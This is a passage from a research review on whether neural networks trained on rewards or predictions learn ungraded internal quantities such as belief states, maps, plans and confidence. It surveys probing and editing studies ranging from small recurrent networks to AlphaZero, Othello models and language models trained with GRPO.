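Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks of 50 units on each version, then fitted a linear map from the networks' activity to the 25 calculated probabilities. On new trials, the map explained 61% of the variance in the beliefs in the easier version and 67% in the harder one. Before training, the figures for the same networks were 38% and 41%. Training therefore made the beliefs easier to decode, but about three fifths of the variance explained after training could already be explained before it. An untrained network responds to each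 odour with activity that changes over time, and a linear map can use this activity to estimate how long ago the odour appeared.

Networks with just two units predicted reward accurately, but their activity gave a much poorer reconstruction of the beliefs than the activity of larger networks did. The task therefore did not require the full belief state, and larger networks encoded more of it than they needed. Reconstructions also improved with size in untrained networks, so some of the improvement did not come from learning.

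The researchers also froze the random internal connections of some networks and trained only the final step, which turned activity into a prediction. With suitable starting settings, these networks predicted reward nearly as well as fully trained ones, and a linear map could read beliefs from them too. The fully trained networks differed in how their activity changed over time. In the harder version, the correct belief settles about 15 steps after an unrewarded odour but only about 10 steps after a reward. Every trained network also took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward. The best of the frozen random networks took about 200 steps after either.

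In another task, rewards were small in some blocks of five trials and large in others, and the network had to infer the current block from the rewards. A trained network's activity stayed in a different region for each kind of block, even between trials. Training on reward predictions had led the network to track a hidden variable it was never given.

These networks, however, were trained on a more informative signal than an outcome reward. When a reward is either 0 or 1, predicting it under a squared penalty is the same as giving its probability and being graded by the Brier score. For example, after 2.6 seconds without a reward in the harder version, the chance that one arrives in the next step is about 0.3, and a network that predicts reward accurately has to reflect this. The networks also took no actions, so the experiment can't show what an agent would learn from the results of its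 choices.

Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to act in environments they could only partly observe, using Q-learning to learn the value of each action. The researchers calculated the belief state at each step and estimated the mutual information between it and the network's activity, which measures in bits how much knowing one reveals about the other. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

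In their simplest environment, the agent walks down a corridor to a crossroads and turns one way to find a treasure worth 4. Its first observation shows which way to turn, and it must remember this until it reaches the crossroads. In a corridor of length 50, the belief state contains at most 6.67 bits of information. The best agents' networks carried about 6.5 bits of it, and no agent with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum reward.

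Five bits is much more than the agent needs to choose well, because the direction of the turn is a single bit. Much of the extra information is probably there because the network learns to predict values. With a discount factor of 0.98, the treasure is worth about 1.5 at the start of the corridor and close to 4 at the crossroads, so a network that predicts values accurately has to represent how far the agent has walked. Lambrechts and colleagues note that predicting values generally takes a richer summary of the past than choosing the best action.

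Across types of recurrent network and stages of training, agents with more information about the belief state tended to earn more reward. The rank correlation was between 0.62 and 0.67 in four of the five environments and 0.30 in the fifth, a simulated mountain hike. The correlation doesn't show that better beliefs caused better performance, since a network that is easier to train could improve at both.

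The strongest result comes from an experiment in which Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the network's information about the relevant variables rose and its information about the irrelevant ones fell, so it was not simply storing everything it observed. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy.

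Training shifted the balance of information in the network's memory towards what affected the reward, but it didn't remove the irrelevant information. With four irrelevant variables in the corridor task, the network still carried more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to know about them.

### Agents that face a new task each episode

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on families of tasks. Each episode presented a new task from the family, and the network had 20 steps to infer that task's properties. In ten of the families, the network predicted the next observation and was trained with the logarithmic score, which rewards accuracy. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two levers with unknown payoffs, and training rewarded it for the payoffs it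 received.

The levers are a good test because the best player needs to know how uncertain its estimates are. A lever with one win and one loss has the same estimated chance of winning, one half, as a lever with five wins and five losses. But the first is more worth trying because it is more likely to be much better than one half, in which case the player can use it for the rest of the episode. If each pull either wins or loses, the player only needs to remember the number of wins and losses on each lever.

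The trained agents earned almost exactly as much as an ideal player that kept these statistics. To compare the two, Mikulik and colleagues trained another network to translate between the agents' memories and the ideal player's statistics. When an agent's memory was translated into the statistics, choices based on the translation earned nearly the same reward. Translating in the other direction worked less well.

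The likely reason is that the trained agents remembered unnecessary details. In a coin-tossing task, for example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they should lead to the same prediction. The ideal predictor's memory is identical after both sequences, but a trained network's may differ. Mikulik and colleagues didn't find this surprising, because the training didn't penalise keeping extra details. It is also consistent with Nayebi's theorem on memory, which limits what a competent agent can forget but allows it to keep more than it needs.

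In a control on the lever tasks, the researchers could often translate an untrained network's memory into the ideal player's statistics about as accurately as a trained network's. They suspect that a large random network gives almost every history its own pattern of activity, from which the translator can work out the counts. The translation therefore doesn't show that training taught the agents to count, although the trained agents' choices show that they used what they had seen.

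The same ambiguity affects *Echo of Bayes* (2025), which tested recurrent networks trained with model-free methods in two partially observable environments. Probes of their activity reconstructed belief states that closely matched the correct ones. The paper proposes that the networks' memories carry out approximate Bayesian inference. This hypothesis predicts the close match, but a powerful enough probe could get the same result from a network that only stored its observations, by doing the inference itself.

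### Three criteria for representing a probability

*Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), a short conference paper, directly challenges the positive results. It repeats two of Orhan and Ma's tasks and finds that probes can decode the posterior from the trained networks, as the earlier work suggested. But it argues that decoding isn't enough to establish a probabilistic representation, and proposes three further criteria.

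| Criterion | Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The representation should still work in new conditions | Train with weak signals, then test with stronger ones | The networks did not consistently beat a benchmark that assumes the same uncertainty on every trial |
| Invariance | The representation should discard details that don't affect the posterior | Train a probe to reconstruct the original inputs | Most networks kept nearly as much of their inputs as a network built to copy them |
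| Simplicity | Later stages should be able to read the uncertainty easily | Compare a linear probe for the variance with a more powerful one | Training did not consistently make the variance easier for a linear probe to read |

In their full paper, Kalburge and Lengyel concentrate on the second criterion. They compared trained networks with two benchmarks, one that copies its inputs and one built to represent only the posterior. An ideal representation would let a probe recover the posterior but not the inputs. On both tasks from the conference paper, the trained networks rearranged their inputs but compressed them no more than the copying network did.

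A network can pass the test in two ways. In a strong probabilistic representation, the network keeps only the posterior. In a weak one, it may also keep the inputs, but a linear probe can isolate the posterior. The trained networks didn't consistently meet even the weaker standard. In cue combination, a linear probe could read the posterior just as well from a copy of the inputs as from the network. In the task of adding two positions, the probe did better on the trained networks than on the copy, but the gap between it and a more powerful probe was no smaller than before training.

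Kalburge and Lengyel also tested recurrent networks that tracked a moving object from noisy measurements. Orhan and Ma had regarded success at this kind of task as clear evidence that networks represent uncertainty, because the best way to use each new measurement depends on how uncertain the previous estimate was. The standard solution, the Kalman filter, keeps an estimate and its variance and updates both with each measurement.

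The trained networks tracked the object accurately, but the posterior was considerably harder to decode from them than from either benchmark. The posterior became harder to decode as training went on, while the inputs became easier to reconstruct. The result was much the same when the researchers reduced the networks from 13 units to 5, although they had expected the smaller size to force the networks to summarise their inputs.

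A tracking network can do without a running variance because old measurements soon stop mattering. With Kalburge and Lengyel's settings, a measurement's weight in the best estimate falls by more than half with each later step. A filter that used only the latest 13 measurements was almost indistinguishable from one that used them all.

### Whether failing the criteria shows that the quantity is absent

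These failures don't show that a network lacks the probability. A network that calculated a posterior in some units but kept the raw inputs in others would still fail the test of invariance. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with their weaker standard, and agree that discarding information can be a mistake if an agent doesn't know what it will need later.

The networks on the first two tasks were also under little pressure to discard information, because their 200 hidden units had room for a full copy of the 100 inputs. Kalburge and Lengyel list smaller networks, added noise and different training penalties among the conditions that might produce more compression. Lambrechts and colleagues' agents did lose information about variables that had no connection with the reward. The two results are hard to compare, though, because the details that Kalburge and Lengyel's networks kept came from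 signals needed for the task.

A network that fails to generalise from weak signals to strong ones may still represent uncertainty correctly for the weak ones. In cue combination, the networks trained on weak signals first developed activity from which a probe could decode the posterior. By the end of training, they resembled a benchmark that finds the right estimate but assumes the same uncertainty on every trial. Finding that estimate never required the variance, so the networks' estimates did not get worse when they stopped representing it.

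The test of simplicity is better evidence of whether a network uses the quantity, because each network had only one hidden layer and its output was a weighted sum of that layer's activity. If only a powerful nonlinear probe could find the variance in that layer, the output step could not have used it. But this is weak evidence about whether networks learn useful quantities that aren't graded in training, because a network can report the position in cue combination without the variance.

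The criteria do undermine the argument that a network must have calculated the posterior if a probe can decode it, because a powerful probe can calculate the posterior itself from any inputs that the network still holds. The earlier experiments therefore need other evidence that the network calculated it. Hennig and colleagues provide some by showing how activity changes after odours and rewards, and Lambrechts and colleagues do so by showing that the network loses irrelevant information. Orhan and Ma's test with a third signal doesn't provide such evidence. None of these studies changed the network's internal representation of a probability to see whether its output would change accordingly, so they don't show whether the networks used that representation.

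The tracking result is harder to explain away, because the posterior was less decodable from the networks than from a short list of recent measurements. This seems to conflict with Hennig and colleagues' finding that training made beliefs more decodable. A possible explanation is that the networks were trained to produce different outputs. The tracking networks had to report only a best estimate, which depends on the uncertainty indirectly, while Hennig and colleagues' networks had to predict a reward whose expected size depends directly on the probability that it is coming.

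### Whether reward is too weak a signal

An older claim is that agents trained on reward alone learn poor beliefs. *Neural belief states for partially observed domains* (Moreno, Humplik et al., 2018) said the reward signal "may be too weak" to produce a good approximation to the belief state. *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs* (Gangwani, Lehman et al., 2019) called it "generally too weak" and cited the 2018 paper as evidence.

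Moreno and colleagues trained agents in a version of the game Pac-Man that showed only a 5 × 5 window of a 15 × 19 maze, and in a task where a rolling robot had to discover the right order for visiting numbered tiles. Some agents learned only from the task, while others also practised predicting the true state of the environment, which the researchers revealed during training. The second group earned significantly more reward. In the maze, a separate model could also predict the full state much better from their internal activity. Agents that practised predicting their own observations, without being told the true state, improved less.

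This is good evidence that an agent trained on reward can fail to learn something useful. But some of the improvement in reward may have come from faster learning in general, since extra predictions give a network more feedback at each step. The test of beliefs also covered the entire maze, including places that might not have mattered for the agent's next moves. Lambrechts and colleagues' results suggest that an agent trained for reward would learn less about those places than about nearby dangers, so its score on this test would understate how much useful information it had.

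The later experiments contradict the stronger version of the claim, at least for small tasks. However, none of them used an outcome reward alone.

| Experiment | What training graded | Did the agent act? |
|---|---|---|
| Orhan and Ma, positions | Squared error of an estimate | No |
| Orhan and Ma, categories | Logarithmic score of a probability | No |
| Hennig and colleagues | Predictions of future reward | No |
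| Lambrechts and colleagues | Predicted values of actions | Yes |
| Mikulik and colleagues, predictions | Logarithmic score of a prediction | No |
| Mikulik and colleagues, levers | Reward, and predictions of future reward | Yes |
| Moreno and colleagues, agents without belief training | Reward, and predicted values | Yes |

The lever tasks come closest to training agents on outcomes alone, because their agents learned by policy gradients rather than by estimating the value of each action. But the training objective also included a term for predicting future reward, and the researchers often got similar results when they translated the memories of untrained networks. Lambrechts and colleagues expected agents trained by policy gradients to resemble their own, but left testing this to future work.

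The small tasks also made the reward easier to learn from. An agent that seldom receives a reward can't learn much from it about what it needs to know, however valuable that knowledge would be. In the corridor, Lambrechts and colleagues biased the agent's random exploration towards the crossroads, because it would rarely have reached the treasure by wandering aimlessly. Moreno and colleagues' robot had to learn to steer while also searching for the right sequence of tiles.

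Gangwani and colleagues showed that a signal from the task can improve an agent's beliefs. Their agents learned simulated movement tasks by imitating an expert. Agents that trained their memory and their choices together, with extra practice at predicting observations and actions, did substantially better than agents that learned to predict observations first and to act afterward. Predicting observations provides plenty of feedback, but the agent doesn't learn from it which parts of the environment matter for the task.

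## Studies of trained game-playing and navigation agents

In the small tasks of the previous section, researchers could calculate the right belief and then look for it in the agent. They usually can't do this for more capable agents in more complicated environments, so they guess which quantities would have helped the trained agent and test whether its network contains them. The training signal still matters, because some of the best-known game-playing systems learn by predicting results as well as by trying to win.

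### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained recurrent networks to navigate simulated copies of real houses. The agents couldn't see, and at each step they received only the goal's position and their own position and direction, all relative to where they had started. They were rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. Neither the reward nor the network's design involved a map. The researchers used a policy-gradient method, and such methods usually also train the network to predict its future reward.

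In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Their routes scored 62.9% for efficiency, where 100% means always taking the shortest route and a failed attempt counts as zero. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way scored 46%, even when given the correct direction to turn at each wall. Without memory, the agents almost never succeeded, and their performance improved with longer memory up to about 1,000 steps.

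To find out what the memory contained, the researchers let an agent walk from the start to the goal, then gave its final memory to a second agent trained to use such memories. On the same trip, the second agent took shortcuts and scored 85.0% for efficiency, compared with the first agent's 62.9%. Only part of this gain came from the memory's contents, because second agents that began with an empty memory scored about 72%, as did those given the memory of an untrained network that had been along the same route. The other 13 points or so came from what the first agent had learned to store. Its memory was just as useful for the return trip, which suggests that it held more than a list of moves.

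Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network, the decoder, to use an agent's memory to draw a floor plan of the areas within 2.5 metres of where the agent had been. The overlap between the drawn and true plans (the area they share divided by the area that either covers) averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network. The map could therefore be decoded, but only roughly. Some of the accuracy came from what the decoder had learned about houses in general. For instance, when an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

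The agents' memory was selective. The researchers decoded an agent's earlier positions less accurately when those positions were on a detour that had looped back on itself. This resembles the loss of irrelevant information in Lambrechts and colleagues' small networks. The agents did keep track of collisions, which they had no sensor for and had to infer from moving less far than expected. A linear probe predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and with 96% accuracy from just 10 of the network's 3,072 units.

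When the researchers repeated the floor-plan test on agents with a depth camera, they found no conclusive evidence of a map. They suspect these agents could rely on simpler strategies, and an agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them. Another blind agent, which trained in only one house, memorised the shortest routes there. It always succeeded in that house but never in a new one. Whether the same kind of reward leads to a map can therefore depend on what the agent can observe and how much its surroundings vary.

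None of these tests changed the position of a wall in an agent's memory to see whether the agent would then take a different route. The transplant shows that the stored information can guide an agent trained to use it, which a probe could not show. But it doesn't establish that the original agent used a map in the same way.

### Plans that researchers could change

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did make this kind of change in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a study of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid with walls. It can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Agents usually earn points for getting boxes onto targets and for finishing the puzzle, but none for planning. The agent in this study had no built-in world model or planning procedure, but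 its design suited the game. Each of the network's three main layers had 32 units for every square of the grid, and the network went through three rounds of computation before each move.

The researchers guessed that the agent might represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. Linear probes predicted both much better from the network's activity than from the raw grid. This comparison favours the network, because the raw-grid probes used at most a 3 × 3 patch, while the network could combine information from further away.

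When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately, as one would expect if it used the extra time to improve its plan.

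Bush and colleagues then designed puzzles with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent took the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the pattern that their probe associated with "never" to the activity for the squares along the short route. They also added the pattern for the first step of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 puzzles of each kind, with random edits of similar size for comparison.

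| What the edit was meant to redirect | Layer edited | Edits based on the probe | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's own path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's own path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| The path of a box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| The path of a box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the agent used the decoded plan. The edits specified only the squares to avoid and the first step to take, so the agent had to work out the rest of the long route itself. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed to the long route. Random edits were much less successful than the edits based on the probe. Their success varied greatly, which suggests that some disturbances divert the agent regardless of what they represent. In Okcu and colleagues' study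 of a language model on a grid, the edits worked no better than random ones.

The plans also appeared at about the same time in training as the behaviour they might explain. Bush and colleagues saved 50 copies of the agent early in training and found that the copies whose plans were easier to decode also gained more from extra computation time. They report evidence of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but say it is unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

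### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its reward depended only on the results of its own games, but its network was trained to predict, from each position, both the result and the moves favoured by a look-ahead search. Training therefore graded its estimate of who was winning, but not the concepts that human players use to reach such an estimate, such as king safety.

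In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used linear probes to look for chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program that evaluates positions with formulas written by people, and added 116 of their own. They trained each probe on about 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games and compared it with a probe trained on the raw board. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activity than from the board, and became more predictable as AlphaZero trained.

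From the tenth layer, probes of AlphaZero's network explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score. This isn't very surprising, since that score estimates who is winning, which AlphaZero was also trained to estimate. A better example of an unrewarded quantity is whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move. Probes could predict this too, more accurately in later layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, although AlphaZero also has a separate search to do this.

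The researchers examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can omit such a capture because Stockfish's search will find it, but there is more reason for AlphaZero's network to account for it. The probe had apparently detected information that AlphaZero's network represented and Stockfish's score left out.

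Other concepts were hard or impossible to decode, especially those involving pawns. This may be partly because the probes could use only a small share of the network's units, and a concept that involves many pawns may be spread over more of them. Threats were easier to decode from early layers than from late ones. The network might have used this information and then discarded it, or converted it into a form that a linear probe can't decode.

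McGrath and colleagues caution that their probes measure only correlation, so the network may not use the concepts that can be decoded from it. Testing whether it does would be difficult, because chess concepts depend on one another. For example, if a queen can't move without exposing its king to check, no change to the position can remove the threat to the queen without changing much else. Editing the network's activity directly avoids that problem, but it might produce a pattern of activity that never occurs in real positions, and the network's response might then reveal little about how it normally works.

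### What MuZero's model predicts well and badly

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out where each move leads. Its successor, MuZero, has to learn where moves lead. It turns the current position into an internal state, and a learned model then predicts the next internal state and the reward for each action the search considers. Training compares the model's predictions of rewards, values and the agent's own choices with what happened and with the results of the search. The model is never trained to predict the next board or screen, so the details of the next state are an unrewarded quantity. MuZero is designed to search with the model before every move, but it is uncertain how much the model has learned.

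In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 agents on three tasks with no randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the video game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions earned. When the actions were ones the agent would usually take, predictions a few steps ahead were almost exact, but the errors grew steadily over longer series, up to the limit of 10 steps, or 5 in Breakout.

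The errors were also larger for actions that the agent was unlikely to choose. On the first two tasks, models from early in training were poor at judging the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because a search won't find a better policy if the model undervalues it. MuZero's model is only meant to get the values right (value equivalence), but He and colleagues found that its values weren't fully accurate even for the agent's own behaviour.

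To test how useful the models were for planning, the researchers ran the search without the learned policy that normally suggests which actions to consider. They also removed the learned value estimates, so that the result depended on the model. On the pole-balancing task, the search worked to some extent, but much worse than one using the true rules. On the other two tasks, it failed completely. With the learned policy's guidance, searching improved modestly on the policy alone in the first two tasks, but not in Breakout. The guidance also helped, He and colleagues found, by keeping the search to actions where the model was more accurate.

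These results seem less favourable than those of Letcher and colleagues, whose recovered model of a simulated arm worked even for new goals. However, their agent had trained on four goals, while each MuZero agent had only one. Their method also calculated the model afterwards instead of using one the agent had built. MuZero's model was most accurate where the agent tended to go, which is also where accurate predictions would have increased its reward most.

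### Othello networks that learn from predictions

Many discussions of hidden world models begin with *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). The study trained a small transformer to predict the next move in lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players trap and flip each other's discs on an 8 × 8 board. The network received no reward for playing and never saw a board or the rules. But every legal move must flip at least one disc, so a network that represents where each player's discs are can predict much better which moves may come next.

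Li and colleagues trained one network on random legal games and another on games between experts. They then used probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the results for both networks and an untrained one, using the most accurate layer for each probe.

| | Random legal games | Expert games | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games used in training | 20 million | About 112,000 | None |
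| Top prediction was an illegal move | 0.01% | 5.17% | 93.29% |
| Squares misread by a linear probe | 20.4% | 23.6% | 26.7% |
| Squares misread by a nonlinear probe | 1.7% | 9.4% | 25.4% |

The linear probes did badly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The players alternate, so the same black disc counts as "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next. A linear probe trained with these labels could recover the state of the board.

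The network also used its representation of the board to predict moves. Li and colleagues edited the network's activity so that a probe read a different disc on one square, and the predicted moves could change to match. Nanda and colleagues controlled the predictions with a simpler edit, adding a fixed pattern to the activity. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), edits of this kind worked only at certain layers, and the network seemed to develop and use its representation of the board about halfway through its layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates this representation and then uses it to predict legal moves.

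The network trained on expert games represented the board less accurately, which led to a dispute. Some commentators took this as a sign that learning to play well makes a network discard whatever good play doesn't require. They imagined a version of Othello with a button that wins on the first move. The best possible agent would press the button and learn nothing about the board. Chess endgame tables are a real example, since they give perfect moves for positions with few pieces but contain none of the concepts players use.

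Others replied that very different networks can play perfectly, some by tracking the board and some by rules of thumb, and that developers stop training most systems long before they are perfect. On this view, what a network keeps depends on how training works and can't be deduced from what the best policy requires. The two sides disagreed less about large general models. Even a commentator who expected reward to remove irrelevant knowledge thought such a model would keep most of what it had learned because it has so much capacity, but that a small model made from it for a single job might not.

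The Othello networks can't settle the dispute, because neither learned from reward. Both learned to predict the next move, and the expert network was trained on the losers' moves as well as the winners'. The other network also had nearly 180 times as many games to learn from, so the expert network may have learned less about everything. The first argument could still be partly right, because experts avoid many legal moves, and a network that predicts experts loses little by not knowing whether those moves are legal. A fairer test would train both networks on the same number of games, then compare them with an agent that received the same lists of moves but was rewarded for winning.

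### Prediction with hidden cards

In Othello the moves determine the board, so a network that has learned the rules can work out the board with certainty. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to poker, where players can't see each other's cards. They trained a model based on GPT-2, an early language model, to fill in missing parts of records from more than two million simulated hands.

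A nonlinear probe of the model's activity identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, compared with about 80% for a linear probe. The researchers also probed for equity, an estimate of the hand's chance of winning, when the model could see only one player's private cards. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulations, so they accounted for roughly 35% of the variance.

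The equity result is more relevant here because equity, the chance of winning, depends on cards that the model can't see. The simulated players based their bets partly on estimates of equity, so tracking it would help a model predict those bets. Poker is therefore another case of learning a quantity because it improves predictions, and the result reveals little about what an agent rewarded for winning money would learn.

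The evidence is also weaker than for Othello. The main results come from probes alone, without edits to test whether the model used what the probes found. The type of hand can be worked out from the cards in the record, and equity was easiest to decode in the earliest layers, closest to the input. As Kalburge and Lengyel's work on small networks suggests, a powerful probe may be calculating these quantities itself from a copy of the cards.

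### Choosing what to look for

Every probe starts with a researcher's idea of what the agent might know. If the idea is slightly wrong, the probe may miss something the network represents clearly, as the linear probes for black and white discs did. An agent may also rely on quantities that nobody has thought of. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tries to reduce this problem by extracting concepts from AlphaZero without naming them in advance. It then tests whether four leading grandmasters can learn the concepts from example positions. The paper found only some of the possible concepts, and its test favours those that people can learn.

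Sokoban and blind navigation are good tasks for finding a plan or a map if agents can learn one, but they are not typical. Sokoban is a standard test of planning because careless moves can't be undone, and Wijmans and colleagues made their agents blind to rule out ways of navigating without a map. McGrath and colleagues and Wijmans and colleagues did report what they failed to find as well as what they found. But a study that found nothing at all would be harder to interpret and probably harder to publish, since the probe might have missed something the agent had learned. We therefore can't estimate how often agents learn unrewarded quantities by counting the published studies that found one.

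## Language models rewarded only for correct answers

Many language models learn to reason by answering questions that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward leaves out the model's chance of being right, although estimating that chance would help the model decide when to keep checking, start again or warn the user.

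### Training on checkable answers

Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several solutions to the same question. GRPO scores each solution by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

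The group's average is an estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly, but the training program calculates it and the model never sees it. Unlike the training of many game-playing and navigation agents, GRPO doesn't teach the model to predict its future reward, so it is a purer case of outcome reward.

Language models rewarded only for correct answers have already been through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Pretraining uses the logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. A model may therefore be able to estimate whether an answer is right before it earns any reward for right answers. Researchers have to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning to find out what the outcome reward adds.

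### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, which gives its stated confidence. They can also calculate its output probability, the probability it gave to the words it wrote. A third method is to train a probe to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right.

The probability that a language model outputs an answer can differ from its belief that the answer is right. Suppose the evidence gives one answer a 70% chance of being right and another 30%. A model trained to predict text does best by giving them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A model that receives a reward of 1 for each right answer gets an average reward of 0.7 if it always gives the first answer, but only 0.58 if it gives each answer in proportion to its chance of being right. Training therefore pushes the output probability of the first answer towards 1, even though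 its chance of being right is still 0.7.

Written reasoning makes a model's output probabilities a worse guide to whether its answer is correct. If the reasoning settles on 12, the model will almost certainly write 12 as its answer, even if it was guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason its trained model had such high output probabilities.

The reward doesn't directly affect the model's stated confidence, because the model usually states none during training. Researchers ask for it afterwards, so the confidence it states depends on what it learned in pretraining and on side effects of the reward training.

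Calibration error and AUROC are useful scores for comparing these measures. Researchers calculate calibration error by sorting answers into groups by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging the gaps. A model that is right 63% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.63 has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence does this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

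Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward based only on correctness, once on HotpotQA-Modified, a set of questions about texts, and once on mathematics. They then compared several measures of confidence in the same answers.

| Measure of confidence | AUROC, questions about texts | Calibration error | AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
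| Output probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Separate language model trained to judge answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

Output probability was the best guide to which answers were right on the questions about texts, although it was far too high on average. On mathematics, it barely beat guessing, and the probe did better. The separate judge reads only the question and the written solution, so its success doesn't show what the trained model represents internally.

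Stated confidence was useless on both. The model answered 63% of the questions about texts correctly, and the table gives a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5, the same figures it would have had if it had claimed complete confidence every time.

The best measure of confidence also varies between models. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that the stated confidence of models trained on human ratings was better calibrated than their output probabilities.

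### How calibration changes during training

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. On the AIME 2024 competition, its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5% and its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They don't name the confidence measure beside this result, but the overconfidence figures they report with it match their figures for output probability, which they define as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. A product of 0.88 over 1,000 tokens would require a typical probability of about 0.9999 per token, so the reported figure may be an average per token or may cover only the final answer.

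The table gives their results before and after training, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems. Overconfidence is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in the groups of answers where confidence is higher. Under the paper's formula, overconfidence could never exceed the calibration error, so the researchers probably averaged over those groups alone.

| | Output probability, before | Output probability, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
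|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Ma and colleagues describe this as a loss of calibration, but that depends on the measure. Calibration error fell for both kinds of confidence because the model was right more often. Overconfidence rose for output probability but fell for stated confidence. The clearest loss is in the last row, where both kinds of confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

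Damani and colleagues found a similar pattern. On questions like those in training, the calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37 as accuracy improved. On six other sets of questions, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Accuracy hardly changed on those sets, so they give better evidence that training made the model overstate its confidence.

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the reward. The expected reward for a question is the total probability the model gives to correct responses, so a model can maximise it by always writing the same correct response. But a model that divides its probability among several correct responses gets the same expected reward, as they acknowledge in the proof in their appendix. The pressure to settle on one response is stronger when the model can't be sure which answer is right, as in the example with chances of 70% and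 30%.

### A reward with a Brier term

Damani and colleagues tried adding an accuracy reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence, q, and receives

1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where 1[correct] is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the first term averages p. The second is the Brier penalty, which averages p(1 − p) + (p − q)². Subtracting it from p leaves p² − (p − q)². This is highest when q equals p, and its value is then p².

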